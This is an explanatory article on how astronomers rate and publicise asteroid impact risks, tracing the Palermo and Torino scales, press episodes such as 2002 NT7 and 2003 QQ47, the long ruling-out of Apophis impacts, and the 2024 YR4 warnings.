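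Including time can change a rating greatly. Computer simulations suggest that Eros, an asteroid big enough to end civilisation, has about one chance in a million of hitting Earth around a million years from now. Its Palermo value for that possible impact is −3.9, because the chance that some asteroid will hit with at least that much energy in that time is about 0.8%, roughly 8,000 times greater.

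Chesley and colleagues suggested who should take an interest at different values. Between −5 and −3, only the people running the search need to know. Above −2, moderate public interest is reasonable. The public should be told about a value above 0, which might justify concern. When they finished the paper in January 2002, no asteroid had scored above 0.

### "On a collision course"

By then journalists had been writing about possible impacts for four years, with and without the scale. In 2000 a very small object called 2000 SG344, perhaps a discarded rocket stage, appeared to have about one chance in 500 of hitting Earth. The IAU's reviewers confirmed the figure within their 72-hour review period, which ended on a Friday afternoon, and JPL and the IAU announced it. Within a few hours, new observations ruled that impact out. *2003 QQ47* (Morrison, 2003) reprints an account of the episode by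 Morrison, Binzel, Chapman and the astronomer Duncan Steel. Nobody was available over the weekend to correct the statements, so they stood for days after the impact had been ruled out. The original calculation was correct and was revised when new data arrived, but the astronomers had followed their rules to the letter while the data were improving daily.

On 18 July 2002, automatic monitoring systems listed the asteroid 2002 NT7, about 2 km across, on their web pages with about one chance in 100,000 of hitting Earth on 1 February 2019. More observations were coming in, so the astronomers decided against a formal review or any statement. On 24 July the BBC found the listing and reported that the asteroid was "on a collision course with Earth" and was "the most threatening object yet detected in space." Yeomans gave six interviews to BBC reporters that night, most of which began from the assumption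 that there would be a collision. Two days later astronomers ruled out the 2019 impact, and by 1 August they had also ruled out a less likely one in 2060.

The BBC's superlative had some basis, because 2002 NT7 had scored +0.18 on the Palermo Scale, about one and a half times the background risk. Mulligan and Chapman describe how Peiser's online newsletter and prominent British and American news media seized on this as the first positive value ever. CNN also used the Palermo Scale at first, then switched to the Torino Scale within hours. Mulligan and Chapman compare the fuss to calling a 2001 plane crash the worst transport disaster of the century when the century was less than a year old. The value may not even have been the first positive one, because ESA's list of the highest Palermo values has 1950 DA, an asteroid that might hit in 2880, at +0.17 in April 2002, three months earlier.

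Astronomers also disagree about the Torino rating of 2002 NT7. Morrison and his co-authors wrote that it stayed at 0, very close to 1, while ESA's list has it at 1. The arithmetic supports ESA's rating. Binzel had tied level 1 to the yearly chance of an impact. By D'Abramo's formula for the background rate, an asteroid of 2 km or more hits Earth about once in 4 million years, so one chance in 100,000 is about forty times the chance in a given year.

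2002 NT7 scored higher than 2024 YR4 on the Palermo scale (+0.18 against −0.20) but lower on the Torino scale (at most 1 against 3). Large asteroids hit so rarely that even a tiny probability can exceed the background risk, whereas a 60-metre asteroid needs a probability of several percent. The Torino level is more useful to a reader who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit, and the Palermo value is more useful to an astronomer deciding what to observe. Mulligan and Chapman suggested that astronomers could quietly redefine the Torino level as the Palermo value plus 2.5, rounded, without changing many ratings. For 2002 NT7, the case that prompted their paper, that rule would have given a 3, the level for a 1% chance or more.

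Most of the astronomers concluded that they needed to have responsible statements ready for the press. Thirteen months later a British agency had such a statement ready, but the result was worse.

A telescope in New Mexico found the asteroid 2003 QQ47, about 1.2 km wide, on 24 August 2003. Six days of observations gave one chance in 909,000 of an impact on 21 March 2014, and a Torino rating of 1. On 2 September the British government-funded Near Earth Object Information Centre issued a press release about it. Reuters reported the story, and the headlines included "Armageddon set for March 21, 2014" and "Earth is Doomed." By that evening new observations had ruled out the 2014 impact, and the next day the centre withdrew its release.

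The centre's staff defended themselves in a second statement, saying that almost every report had given the true odds and mentioned that the rating would probably fall. Kevin Yates, who managed the project, hoped that openness would dispel the myth that governments hide dangerous asteroids. Morrison agrees that most stories noted the tiny odds, but says they still treated the matter as a serious warning. Peiser, who had accused astronomers of a cover-up in 1999, now accused the centre of making a policy of "crying wolf." The bookmaker William Hill took bets and compared the odds to those of Elvis Presley reappearing and marrying Madonna.

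D'Abramo's formula also shows that there was little to report. Asteroids at least as large as 2003 QQ47 hit Earth about once in 1.2 million years. The rating of 1 was correct, because 2003 QQ47's chance of hitting, one in 909,000, was close to the chance of such an impact in any single year. But the possible impact was ten and a half years away, and over that time another asteroid of that size was about eight times as likely to hit. Because the Torino Scale ignores time, readers could not see this from the rating.

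### What changed in 2005

The label for level 1, "events meriting careful monitoring," made matters worse. NASA's *A Richter Scale for Cosmic Collisions* (1999) reports that Binzel, in launching the scale, said nobody should lose sleep over an asteroid rated 0 or 1. The label suggested otherwise, and writers had to correct that impression. Plus' *Near miss or normal*, for example, told readers that an asteroid meriting careful monitoring is of real interest only to astronomers. Binzel told Rayl that astronomers took the phrase to mean only that they should not ignore the object, while the public took it to mean "uh-oh, astronomers are worried."

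The warnings had also hurt the astronomers. In *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005), Yeomans complained that the public sees NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next. Binzel expected reporters to call any such change a mistake, even though the astronomers had reported the best information they had. Some colleagues preferred to keep possible impacts quiet until they had more data, but the IAU working group on near-Earth objects decided to publish them after a few days of checking and a little more observation.

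Binzel, Morrison, Chapman and Steel published the new text in a book chapter in late 2004, and MIT announced it in April 2005. In MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk*, Binzel said the calculations were "exactly the same." The table compares the 1999 text, as it appeared in TerraDaily's *Asteroid Danger Scale Developed* (1999), with the 2005 text, which NASA still publishes.

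| Level | 1999 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | "No likely consequences." Chance is zero or well below that of a random object of the same size hitting within a few decades, or the object is too small to reach the ground intact | "No hazard." Chance is zero or effectively zero, or the object is too small to do damage except rarely |
| 1 | "Meriting careful monitoring." Collision extremely unlikely, about as likely as a random hit by an object of that size within a few decades | "Normal." A routine discovery with no unusual danger and no cause for public attention or concern. Will very likely return to 0 |
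| 2 | "Meriting concern." Somewhat close but not unusual encounter, collision very unlikely | "Meriting attention by astronomers." Similar encounter, no cause for public attention or concern. Will very likely return to 0 |
| 3 | "Meriting concern." Chance of 1% or more of localized destruction | "Meriting attention by astronomers." Same chance. Will most likely return to 0. Merits attention from the public and officials if less than ten years away |
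| 4 | "Meriting concern." Chance of 1% or more of regional destruction | As level 3, but for regional devastation |
| 5 | "Threatening." Significant threat of regional devastation | "Threatening." Serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation. Governments may need to plan if it is less than ten years away |
| 6 | "Threatening." Significant threat of global catastrophe | "Threatening." Serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe. Governments may need to plan if it is less than thirty years away |
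| 7 | "Threatening." Extremely significant threat of global catastrophe | "Threatening." Unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe this century. Calls for international planning |
| 8 | "Certain collision," localized destruction. Happens once in 50 to 1,000 years | Same, once in 50 to several thousand years |
| 9 | "Certain collision," regional devastation. Happens once in 1,000 to 100,000 years | Same, once in 10,000 to 100,000 years |
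| 10 | "Certain collision," global climatic catastrophe. Happens once in 100,000 years or less often | Same |

The main change in 2005 was to say who should pay attention. In 1999, anyone reading that an asteroid "merits concern" could reasonably assume that they should be concerned. The new text names astronomers, the public, officials or governments at each level up to 7. Binzel had watched Americans ridicule their government's colour-coded terrorism alerts because nobody knew what to do at each colour, and he told Rayl that he had treated those criticisms as if they were aimed at his own scale. But he answered them only in part, because the new text gives ordinary people no action to take. By contrast, the American Red Cross, which Mulligan and Chapman had pointed to, listed separate actions for families, schools and businesses at each terrorism level.

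The 2005 rewording also brought back the time remaining, but only in the text. An asteroid with a 2% chance of hitting in 2060 and one with a 2% chance of hitting in six years still get the same number, but the text calls for public attention only for the second. The rewording also removed the comparison with random impacts from levels 0 and 1. At level 1 that comparison had been misleading, because the text used the risk over a few decades while Binzel's paper used the risk in a single year.

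The 2005 rewording of levels 1 to 4 added that astronomers expected further observations to return the object to 0. Binzel explained that for an asteroid with a 2% chance of impact, the odds are about fifty to one that the danger "will go away" once there are enough data. The added sentence is right about the usual outcome, but a reader who concludes that a 2% chance can be ignored has misunderstood it.

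The level 3 description, that new observations will "most likely" return the asteroid to level 0, can also be false, because the levels have gaps. A 60-metre asteroid with a 70% chance of hitting a populated region would still be at level 3, since the next level for local damage is 8. No asteroid has come anywhere near this probability, but the estimate for one that is going to hit must pass through it.

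Some newspapers presented the rewording as an attempt to reassure people. The Los Angeles Times' *Asteroid Danger Scale Revised to Be Less Alarming* gave the purpose as avoiding "needlessly scaring the public," which is close to how Binzel described it. But this is an awkward message to give anyone who already thinks, as Ventura did in 1998, that the authorities play dangers down.

### Peiser's objection and Marsden's ratio

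Peiser thought the new wording missed the central issue. In *Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* (Britt, 2005), he said this was "the reliability of observational data" and the historical context of the risk, which determines how urgent it is, rather than probability or size. Both scales kept flagging asteroids after only a few days of observation, when nobody could say where they would go.

Marsden had already proposed a formula in 2003 to address a similar complaint, that Torino ratings could "jump all over the place from day to day." His Purgatorio Ratio divides the observation arc by the time until the first possible impact. He told Adler that an event with a ratio below 0.01 is "of no conceivable interest." A minimum ratio would at least keep the earliest jumps out of the news.

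The ratio works well on some of the cases above. For 2003 QQ47, six days of observations and ten and a half years until the possible impact give about 0.0016, so there would have been no press release. For 1997 XF11, 88 days of observations and thirty and a half years give 0.008, so by his own later test Marsden should not have raised the possibility in 1998 of a collision in 2028. The ratio for 2024 YR4 would have passed 0.01 around 24 January 2025, about a month after the first images and three days before the asteroid reached level 3. Marsden's filter would have prevented publicity about its earlier rating of 1 but allowed it for level 3.

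It works because a ratio below 0.01 means that astronomers have at least a hundred times as long left to observe the asteroid as they have had so far, so waiting usually does little harm. But the ratio doesn't account for the probability or energy of an impact. A 2-km asteroid with a 5% chance of hitting in twenty years would be of "no conceivable interest" for its first ten weeks, though most people would want to be told about it.

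Binzel replied to his critics that someone still has to interpret a ratio or a Palermo value, and that the public has nobody at hand to do it. With the Torino Scale, he told Rayl, "the interpretation is all done ahead of time." He compared it to a decoder ring, because a reader who looks up a 1 finds the word "routine" and knows there is no news. He regarded the other scales as useful for other purposes. The statement that new observations would probably return an asteroid to 0 was a partial concession on reliability, since readers could learn from it that the estimate was early.

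Peiser's objection is weaker when applied to poor data, because the impact probability already allows for that. A short observation arc leaves a long strip of possible positions, so the chance for any one place on it is small. Marking the probability down again for unreliability would count the same weakness twice. The objection is stronger when applied to the calculation itself. Chesley and colleagues admit that computed probabilities may be wrong by a factor of ten or more, though usually by much less, because nobody knows exactly how large the measurement errors are. The Torino Scale cannot show this. It also doesn't show how soon the estimate will change, which may take days for a bright new asteroid and years for one that has moved out of sight. The 2005 text predicts the direction of the change but not its timing.

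### After the rewording

The promise at level 1 has held up. According to ESA's *Newsletter February 2025* (2025), about 60 objects had reached level 1 since 1999, two or three a year, and all of them had dropped to 0. Only three objects had ever been rated above level 1. Later in 2025, 2025 FA22, an asteroid about a hundred metres wide, reached level 1 with a 1 in 8,300 chance of impact, which further observations ruled out. These outcomes are evidence about the astronomers' forecasts but not about how readers understood the wording.

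There is much less evidence about how readers responded. In 2010 D'Abramo observed that public concern about asteroid announcements had faded over the years, except when the object was hundreds of metres wide and unusually likely to hit within decades. Binzel wanted that pattern, but D'Abramo gives no figures, and other causes could explain it. Reporters were already growing sarcastic about asteroid scares in 2003, when the old wording was still in use. No published experiment seems to have compared the two wordings on ordinary readers, and the consultation that Rayl and MIT News describe was among astronomers.

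An asteroid with a low rating could still make the news after the 2005 rewording. Fox Weather's *What is the 'Torino Scale' when it comes to asteroid impact risk?* describes one rated 1 that "made the news rounds" before observations in mid-March lowered its rating to 0. *The hazard of near-Earth asteroid impacts on earth* (Chapman, 2004) had already identified hyped or misinterpreted predictions and near misses involving small asteroids as the most likely "impact events".

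Astronomers can also quote the new text selectively. When 2024 YR4 reached level 3, ESA's February newsletter described it as an event "meriting attention by astronomers," which is the heading of the yellow levels. The description of level 3 also recommends attention from the public and officials if the encounter is less than ten years away, and this one was less than eight years away.

The word "routine" will be tested more often as two new observatories find more near-Earth objects. Borzych reports that NASA's NEO Surveyor space telescope and the Vera C. Rubin Observatory should together find about ten times as many as astronomers can find now. If ratings of 1 rise in proportion, there will be twenty or thirty a year, or one every two or three weeks.

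## Apophis: a threat removed in stages between 2004 and 2021

In December 2004 an asteroid a few hundred metres across reached level 4 on the Torino Scale, still the highest rating any object has had (Astronomy, *June 19, 2004*, 2026). Its provisional name was 2004 MN4, and its discoverers named it Apophis the following year. The rating concerned a possible impact on 13 April 2029, which astronomers ruled out within three days. They took another sixteen years to rule out the possible impacts on later dates.

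### Eight days in December

Roy Tucker, David Tholen and Fabrizio Bernardi discovered Apophis at Kitt Peak in Arizona on 19 June 2004. They observed it for two nights, then lost it because of telescope scheduling, bad weather and moonlight (Farnocchia, Chesley and colleagues, *Yarkovsky-driven impact risk analysis for asteroid (99942) Apophis*, 2013). Gordon Garradd found it again from Australia on 18 December. Two days later JPL's automatic monitoring system, Sentry, calculated a small chance that it would hit Earth in 2029.

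The June positions would have extended the observation arc from two days to six months, but they were wrong. Chesley (2006), in *Potential impact detection for Near-Earth asteroids*, traces the errors to a faulty clock and a poor match to the background stars. Tholen remeasured the images, and on 23 December JPL and the European monitoring team published their first figures. The two teams had checked each other's results, which satisfied the IAU's requirement for a review.

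| Date in 2004 | Chance of impact in 2029 | Torino level | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December | 0.02% | Not published | Less than two days of December measurements |
| 23 December | 0.4% | 2 | Corrected June positions, for an arc of 187 days |
| 24 December | 1.6% | 4 | Ten more observations |
| 25 December | 2.2% | 4 | More observations |
| 27 December | 2.7% | 4 | More observations |
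| 27 December, evening | Ruled out | 0 | Images from 15 March 2004 |

When its estimated probability peaked, an Apophis impact was about ten times as likely as a random impact by an asteroid of that size before 2029, according to Binzel's statement for the IAU, *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4* (2004). Borzych reports that only one other object, 2024 YR4, has reached level 3 or above. It had a slightly higher peak probability but is much smaller.

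An asteroid's estimated impact probability usually rises while Earth is still within the shrinking strip of possible positions. Britt (2004), in *Asteroid With Chance of Hitting Earth in 2029 Now Being Watched*, and Astronomy's *2004 MN4* both called the case unusual because follow-up observations had raised the risk, but only the size of the rise was uncommon. By the p/q rule, a calibrated forecaster who says 0.4% has at most a 15% chance of ever saying 2.7%.

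JPL told readers early on that the warning would probably be withdrawn. On 23 December, Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas (2004) wrote in *Near-Earth Asteroid 2004 MN4 Reaches Highest Score To Date On Hazard Scale* that the odds would probably change from day to day and should not worry the public. The next day's update, which Britt reprinted, put the chance that new data would rule out an impact at better than 98%, and said this could take days, weeks or months. This is equivalent to giving a 1.6% chance of impact, but it also tells readers what will probably happen next. Britt still explained level 4 with the scale's old label, "events meriting concern," while Binzel's statement a few days later used the new wording.

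On 27 December Jeff Larsen and Anne Descour of the Spacewatch survey in Arizona found the asteroid, faintly visible, in images their project had taken on 15 March, three months before its discovery. These images extended the observations to more than nine months, and none of the paths that remained possible hit Earth in 2029. *Whew! Asteroid Won't Hit Earth in 2029, Scientists Now Say* reported that astronomers had expected to wait days or weeks for such decisive data.

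### A warning few people noticed

The estimated probability of an impact rose over the Christmas holidays, and on 26 December the Indian Ocean tsunami struck. The Space Review's *Revising the Torino Scale* said the mainstream media had rightly concentrated on the tsunami. It did not fault the astronomers, but thought it best that so few people had been following the Apophis story, because this was the most extreme "Chicken Little" case so far.

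Arms Control Wonk's *More on Asteroids* (2004), a blog post written the day after the tsunami, mentioned Apophis under the line "Let's focus on the real threats." It gave the chance of impact as 1 in 63, but that estimate was three days old and had since risen to 1 in 37.

The evidence for light coverage consists of remarks like these, because none of these sources counted articles. The remarks agree with one another, and they are easy to believe because the tsunami struck that same week. The tsunami also makes Apophis a poor test of how the public would react to a 2.7% chance of a regional catastrophe. JPL's careful wording may have helped keep people calm, but the tsunami would have pushed almost any asteroid off the front pages.

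### The error in the images

In January 2005 astronomers bounced radar signals off the asteroid from the Arecibo Observatory in Puerto Rico. *Predicting the Earth encounters of (99942) Apophis* (Giorgini, Benner and colleagues, 2008) reports that the first echo was nearly five standard deviations from the predicted frequency. The cause was a systematic error in the positions measured on the March images that had ended the warning. Two other sources then remeasured those positions.

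The corrected orbit brought the 2029 pass 28,000 km closer, to 5.6 Earth radii from Earth's centre instead of 10.2. Under the earlier orbit, the asteroid was 99.99995% certain not to pass there. Chapman told Astronomy that people who deal with rare disasters such as plane crashes put very little faith in error estimates, and that asteroid specialists might need to learn the same lesson. He had said much the same about JPL's "zero" in 1998.

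Even the nearest plausible path in 2029 stayed about four Earth radii from Earth's centre, and NASA's *Radar Observations Refine the Future Motion of Asteroid 2004 MN4* repeated that a collision that year was ruled out. But a closer pass made the asteroid's path after 2029 much harder to predict.

### Keyholes

As with 1997 XF11, one close pass could set up a later collision. Apophis now orbits the Sun in about 324 days. The 2029 encounter will lengthen that to more than 400 days, and the exact figure depends on how close Apophis passes to Earth. If the new period were 426 days, Apophis would complete six orbits in seven years and return to the same point on 13 April 2036, when Earth would be there too.

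To enter an orbit that would bring it back in 2036, Apophis would have to pass through a keyhole only about 600 metres wide in 2029. Chesley lists keyholes of similar size for 2034, 2035, 2037, 2046 and 2048. If Apophis returned in one of these years and narrowly missed Earth, Earth's gravity could still put it on course for a later collision, so much smaller keyholes lie around the main ones.

This is why ruling out an impact in 2029 left the other dates open. After the first radar measurements, the strip of possible positions in 2029 was about 20,000 km long. All of it was clear of Earth, which excluded an impact that year, but several keyholes lay on it. To rule them out, astronomers had to know the asteroid's position to within hundreds of kilometres, and to confirm that it was heading for one, they would have had to know it to within about a kilometre.

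The encounter also magnifies any remaining uncertainty. Giorgini and colleagues found that, as of July 2005, the possible positions for April 2036 stretched over 152 degrees of the asteroid's path around the Sun, so nobody could say which side of the Sun it would be on.

### What the December all-clear covered

JPL's withdrawal on 27 December made two claims. The first, in the title *Possibility of an Earth Impact in 2029 Ruled Out* (Yeomans, Chesley and Chodas, 2004), was limited to 2029 and has held ever since. The second, in the last sentence, was that no later encounter in the twenty-first century was "of any concern." This was a judgement that the remaining chances were small, but a reader could easily take it to mean that there were none.

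Binzel was more exact three days later. He said that no later encounter that century rated above 1 on the Torino Scale, and that each posed at most a hundredth of the background risk on the Palermo Scale. For an impact in 2036, the Palermo formula puts that limit at about 4 chances in 100,000. Then the radar data came in, and by early 2006 the estimate for 2036, one of the dates JPL had called no concern, was 1 in 6,200, or 16 in 100,000. That was at least four times Binzel's limit, mainly because of the error in the March images. The chance was still small, but ruling out an impact in 2029 had not ruled out later ones.

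Withdrawing a warning for one date can therefore leave it in effect for another. To be understood, a withdrawal has to state which dates it covers, which dates have not been ruled out and their current odds, and the date of the assessment.

### 2036

A radar measurement in August 2005 ruled out an impact in 2035. Another in May 2006 cut the chance of an impact in 2036 to 1 in 24,000, and telescope observations that summer lowered it to 1 in 45,000.

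Some people wanted to act before the odds fell any further. Rusty Schweickart, a former astronaut, urged NASA to put a radio transponder on the asteroid. He argued that if Apophis was heading for the 2036 keyhole, astronomers might not be sure of it until it was too late to push it aside. Chesley's calculations supported the premise. Even if an asteroid were on a collision course, the estimated chance of a 2036 impact could reach only about 1% after the 2013 observations and roughly 20% after those of 2021, so a low estimate would have been weak reassurance.

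Chesley still thought the decision could wait. An asteroid need only move a few kilometres to miss a keyhole, and changing Apophis's speed by a tenth of a millimetre per second would shift it 25 km in about three years. A spacecraft could ram it in the early 2020s and be in time. Chesley also estimated a 95% chance that observations in 2013 would largely rule out an impact in 2036, which gave people a date by which to expect an answer.

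In October 2009 NASA (2009) announced much lower odds of an impact in 2036, based mostly on measurements that Tholen's team had made in Hawaii. In January 2013, on schedule, NASA said that it had "effectively" ruled out the impact, since the chance was now below one in a million. It credited observations from the Magdalena Ridge telescope in New Mexico and the Pan-STARRS telescope in Hawaii, together with new data from the Goldstone radar in California. Farnocchia and colleagues estimated the chance at 7 in a billion without the new radar data, so the telescope observations probably accounted for most of the reduction.

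### 2068

By then astronomers knew the orbit so well that the largest remaining uncertainty was the effect of sunlight. The Sun warms an asteroid's surface, which gives off the heat as the asteroid turns, and the recoil pushes the asteroid very slightly forwards or backwards along its orbit. This is the *Yarkovsky effect*, and its direction depends on which way the asteroid spins, which nobody knew for Apophis. Chesley had estimated that the effect could shift Apophis's position in 2029 by up to 500 km, though less than 200 km was more likely.

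Farnocchia and colleagues simulated Apophis's possible spins, sizes and densities, and found twenty keyholes it might still pass through. The one for 2036 was 616 metres wide but more than 1,500 km from the most likely position. A keyhole for April 2068 was only 2.25 metres wide, but it lay in the middle of the likely region, so it was about 300 times as likely to lead to an impact, with a chance of 2.3 in a million.

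They also tested how much these figures depended on their assumptions. The 2068 estimate stayed between about 1 and 3 in a million. The 2036 estimate varied a thousandfold or more, and was 3 in a million if Apophis was as small as astronomers had previously thought. That is above the one in a million at which NASA was comfortable declaring the impact ruled out. The all-clear for 2036 therefore rested partly on the Herschel space telescope's new measurement of the asteroid's size, at least until the radar data came in.

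The same paper forecast that the 2013 radar observations would not reveal the Yarkovsky effect and that telescope observations between late 2020 and early 2021 would. This forecast was also correct. When Apophis passed 17 million km from Earth in March 2021, the Goldstone radar and the Green Bank radio telescope in West Virginia together measured its distance to within about 150 metres. Combined with recent telescope observations, this reduced the uncertainty about its position in 2029 from hundreds of kilometres to a few. On 25 March NASA (2021) announced that a 2068 impact was impossible and that it was removing Apophis from its risk list.

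### Reporting a few chances in a million

The later odds were thousands of times smaller than the 2004 peak, and the press mostly treated them lightly. The October 2009 announcement, for example, lowered the chance of impact in 2036 from 1 in 45,000 to about 4 in a million and added a newly calculated chance of about 3 in a million for 2068. Counting both dates, the total chance of impact had dropped by about two thirds.

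Most headlines reflected the drop in the odds of an impact in 2036, including Space.com's *Big Asteroid Less Likely to Hit Earth*, Betts's *Apophis is less scary than it used to be* (2009) and Clark's *Rest easy, Earthlings* (2009). New Scientist's *Fresh Asteroid impact risk for "poster child" Apophis* (2009) reported the lower odds for 2036 but told worried readers to add 2068 to their calendars. All four articles worked from the same two numbers, but a reader who saw only the New Scientist headline would have thought that Apophis had become more dangerous.

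Some of the reassurance was too broad. While the estimated chance of an impact in 2036 was still 1 in 45,000, Tholen said in Computerwoche's *Asteroid hunt* that the estimate would change again and would probably fall. Marsden, by then retired, told the magazine that Apophis would not be dangerous for centuries, perhaps a millennium, although astronomers could then predict its position in 2036 only to within a fifth of its orbit.

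In 2013, Yeomans said that NASA's interest in Apophis would be essentially scientific "for the foreseeable future," and the press release did not mention 2068. A few weeks later, NASA's *Apophis Risk Assessment Updated* described the 2-metre keyhole for 2068, with higher odds than those NASA had just called low enough to dismiss for 2036. Malik's Space.com headline, *Whew! Huge Asteroid Apophis Won't Hit Earth in 2036*, at least gave the year, as the site's "Whew!" headline had in 2004.

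NASA's 2021 announcement was the first to cover every date that astronomers could calculate, but Farnocchia still limited the claim, saying that the calculations showed no risk of an impact "for at least the next 100 years."

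## 2024 YR4: a probability that rose to 3.1% in public

The estimated impact probability for the asteroid Apophis peaked in the week of a tsunami, and few people followed it. Twenty years later, astronomers calculated a slightly higher probability for a much smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, and the press followed it for four weeks. Space agencies had already agreed whom to warn about a threatening asteroid and at what probability. In January 2025 they used those rules for the first time outside an exercise.

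NASA's planetary defence office commissioned Todd Borzych, a US Air Force colonel on a fellowship there, to review the episode. He interviewed 36 specialists, read about 900 e-mails and produced the most complete chronology of it.

### Seven weeks up, six days down

ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, discovered 2024 YR4 from Chile on 27 December 2024. The asteroid had passed Earth two days earlier at about twice the Moon's distance, so it was already moving away and getting fainter. The table gives NASA's figures.

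| Date | Chance of impact on 22 December 2032 | Torino level | New evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 December | About 0.05% | 0 | First positions |
| 29 December | Slightly higher | 1 | Two more nights |
| 21 January | 0.55% | 1 | Positions from many small and medium telescopes |
| 27 January | 1.2% | 3 | The Very Large Telescope in Chile, and remeasured early images |
| About 6 February | 1.9% | 3 | More positions from two-metre telescopes |
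| 18 February | 3.1% | 3 | One position each from two telescopes |
| 21 February | 0.28% | 1 | Larger telescopes |
| 24 February | 0.004% | 0 | Larger telescopes |

The figure for 21 February comes from Live Science's *'That's Zero Folks!'*, a phrase Yeomans had used in an e-mail to colleagues about 1997 XF11. According to Borzych, the probability fell below 1% on 20 February and the official closing notice came on 21 February.

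The estimate rose because, as in the strip example, the region of possible positions shrank and Earth stayed inside it. According to *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026), telescopes with mirrors about two metres across made the measurements that raised the estimate to 3%. Moonlight then stopped all observations from 9 to 15 February, and afterwards the asteroid was too faint for most telescopes of that size. Astronomers switched to some of the largest telescopes on Earth, and the new measurements lowered the estimate. ESA reported that its own estimate halved in a single day, 19 February, after observations with the Very Large Telescope.

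Most of these changes were revisions, but some of the rise in January was probably a correction. By late January, the largest remaining source of error was the handful of positions from the days around discovery. Astronomers therefore remeasured some of the first images, in which the fast-moving asteroid had left a streak, using software made for streaks. This gave them better readings of old evidence. The ATLAS team also found new evidence, a faint trail on an image from 25 December, which extended the observation arc by a day at its early end, where more data mattered most.

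Old photographs had settled the cases of 1997 XF11 and Apophis, and astronomers hoped they would do the same for 2024 YR4. The asteroid orbits the Sun every four years, and in the summer of 2016 it should have been bright enough to show up in existing images. On 2 September 2016, the Catalina Sky Survey in Arizona photographed about 30% of the area where it might have been, including the stretch of sky where it must have been if it was going to hit Earth in 2032. Several people searched the images without finding it.

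Astronomers did not announce that Earth was safe, because the asteroid's absence from the images proved little. It would have been at the very limit of what the images could show, and they did not meet the Minor Planet Center's conditions for this kind of evidence. Astronomers also rejected a supposed sighting from 2018, because the asteroid would have been far too faint for that telescope. They were right to be strict, because a month after the March 2004 images had ended the Apophis warning, radar showed that the positions measured on them were wrong.

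The radar specialist Lance Benner told Borzych that the Arecibo radar telescope, which collapsed in 2020, would have had a reasonable chance of keeping 2024 YR4 from reaching level 3. Farnocchia, who did much of JPL's work on the asteroid, estimated that Arecibo could have reached the same precision by 2 January that other telescopes reached only in May.

### Three centres and three figures

Three groups calculated the impact probability: JPL, ESA's centre near Rome, and the private Italian service NEODyS. They all use the asteroid positions that observatories send to the Minor Planet Center, but each has its own software and rules for how much to trust each observatory.

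| | JPL | ESA | NEODyS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Around 21 January | 0.5% | 0.99% | 0.89% |
| 18 February | 3.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% |

The three figures were within 20% of one another at discovery, differed by a factor of two in January, and differed by about a third at the peak. A fourth calculation, by the Japanese space agency, gave slightly lower results throughout.

The January gap was awkward because official warnings would start at 1%. According to *Potential impactor 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2025), a set of slides for the warning network, the groups met the problem by comparing how they weighted the data, which measurements they threw out and how they treated timing errors on 22 and 23 January. They agreed that small differences were acceptable but that everyone should cross 1% at the same time. All three did so on 27 January and made the result official.

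Without this agreement, Europe would have spent a few days warning the public of an asteroid that NASA still rated a routine discovery. But the unanimity on 27 January was partly arranged, so it is weaker evidence than three separate calculations that happened to match. According to Borzych, the groups checked one another's data but kept their own methods. In *Coordinated Planetary Defence in action*, a joint account by members of all three groups, Faggioli, Fenucci and colleagues (2025) say that the independent results "aligned closely" despite differences in method.

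The public heard little about how the three centres' estimates differed at the peak. News reports used JPL's 3.1%, the highest of the three, and so did the closing notice, although it named all three centres. "Between 2 and 3%" would have been a more honest description of the calculation than a figure with a decimal place.

Having several centres also helped when one of them had to close. On 8 January wildfires forced JPL to shut, and its servers went down for the first time in decades. Farnocchia kept working from home in Idaho, and a colleague in New Mexico helped restart the systems. The two European services continued to run throughout.

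### The 1% rule

The rules date from the years after the Apophis scare. In 2013 a United Nations committee endorsed the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) and the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG). NASA coordinates IAWN, a collaboration of observatories and modellers that had 61 signatories in 28 countries according to SMPAG's *Summary of the 24th Meeting of the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group*. In SMPAG, space agencies discuss how to deflect an asteroid. IAWN must issue a warning when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of hitting Earth. Mission planning may start when the chance is above 1%, the object is over 50 metres wide and the possible impact is less than fifty years away.

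The warning about 2024 YR4 went through these steps:

1. On 22 January Kelly Fast, NASA's acting planetary defence officer, told the head of the agency's planetary science division that the estimate could reach 1% in the coming weeks.
2. On 27 January the three centres crossed 1%. Farnocchia told Fast, who called a meeting of IAWN's steering committee.
3. On the evening of 28 January NASA's head of science approved the formal notices. Fast wrote to NASA's acting administrator and, a minute later, to the White House science office, the emergency management agency, the Space Force and the State Department. The notice to NASA's leadership included the sentence "This is not an exercise."
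4. On 29 January Fast notified a longer list of agencies. That night IAWN sent its warning to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs and to the mission planning group.
5. On 30 January the UN office passed the warning on to member states.
6. On 24 February, after the estimate had dropped to 0.004%, Fast sent closing notices to the people and bodies that had received the warnings.

NASA had some difficulty finding the right people in step 3 because a new administration had taken office eight days earlier. NASA's science chief later told Congress that the episode had "wrung out some of the kinks", as The Space Review reported.

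The centres had listed the asteroid on public web pages since December, and ESA was already "showered with media inquiries" before the UN had received anything. Under the IAU's 2001 rules, astronomers had submitted their calculations for a confidential review lasting up to three days. In 2025 the formal warning also took about three days to get from the centres to governments, but anyone could look up the probability in the meantime.

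The fixed threshold mattered because nobody in 2025 had to argue about whether 1.3% was alarming enough, and nobody could reasonably accuse NASA of choosing the moment. In 1998, Marsden had to judge alone, in an afternoon, whether a "small" chance deserved a press sheet. Farnocchia's slides give a rough justification for the 1% level. An asteroid of this size hits Earth about once in 5,000 years, and there should be about a hundred calibrated 1% warnings for each impact, which means a warning every fifty years. A threshold of 0.1% would produce one every five years.

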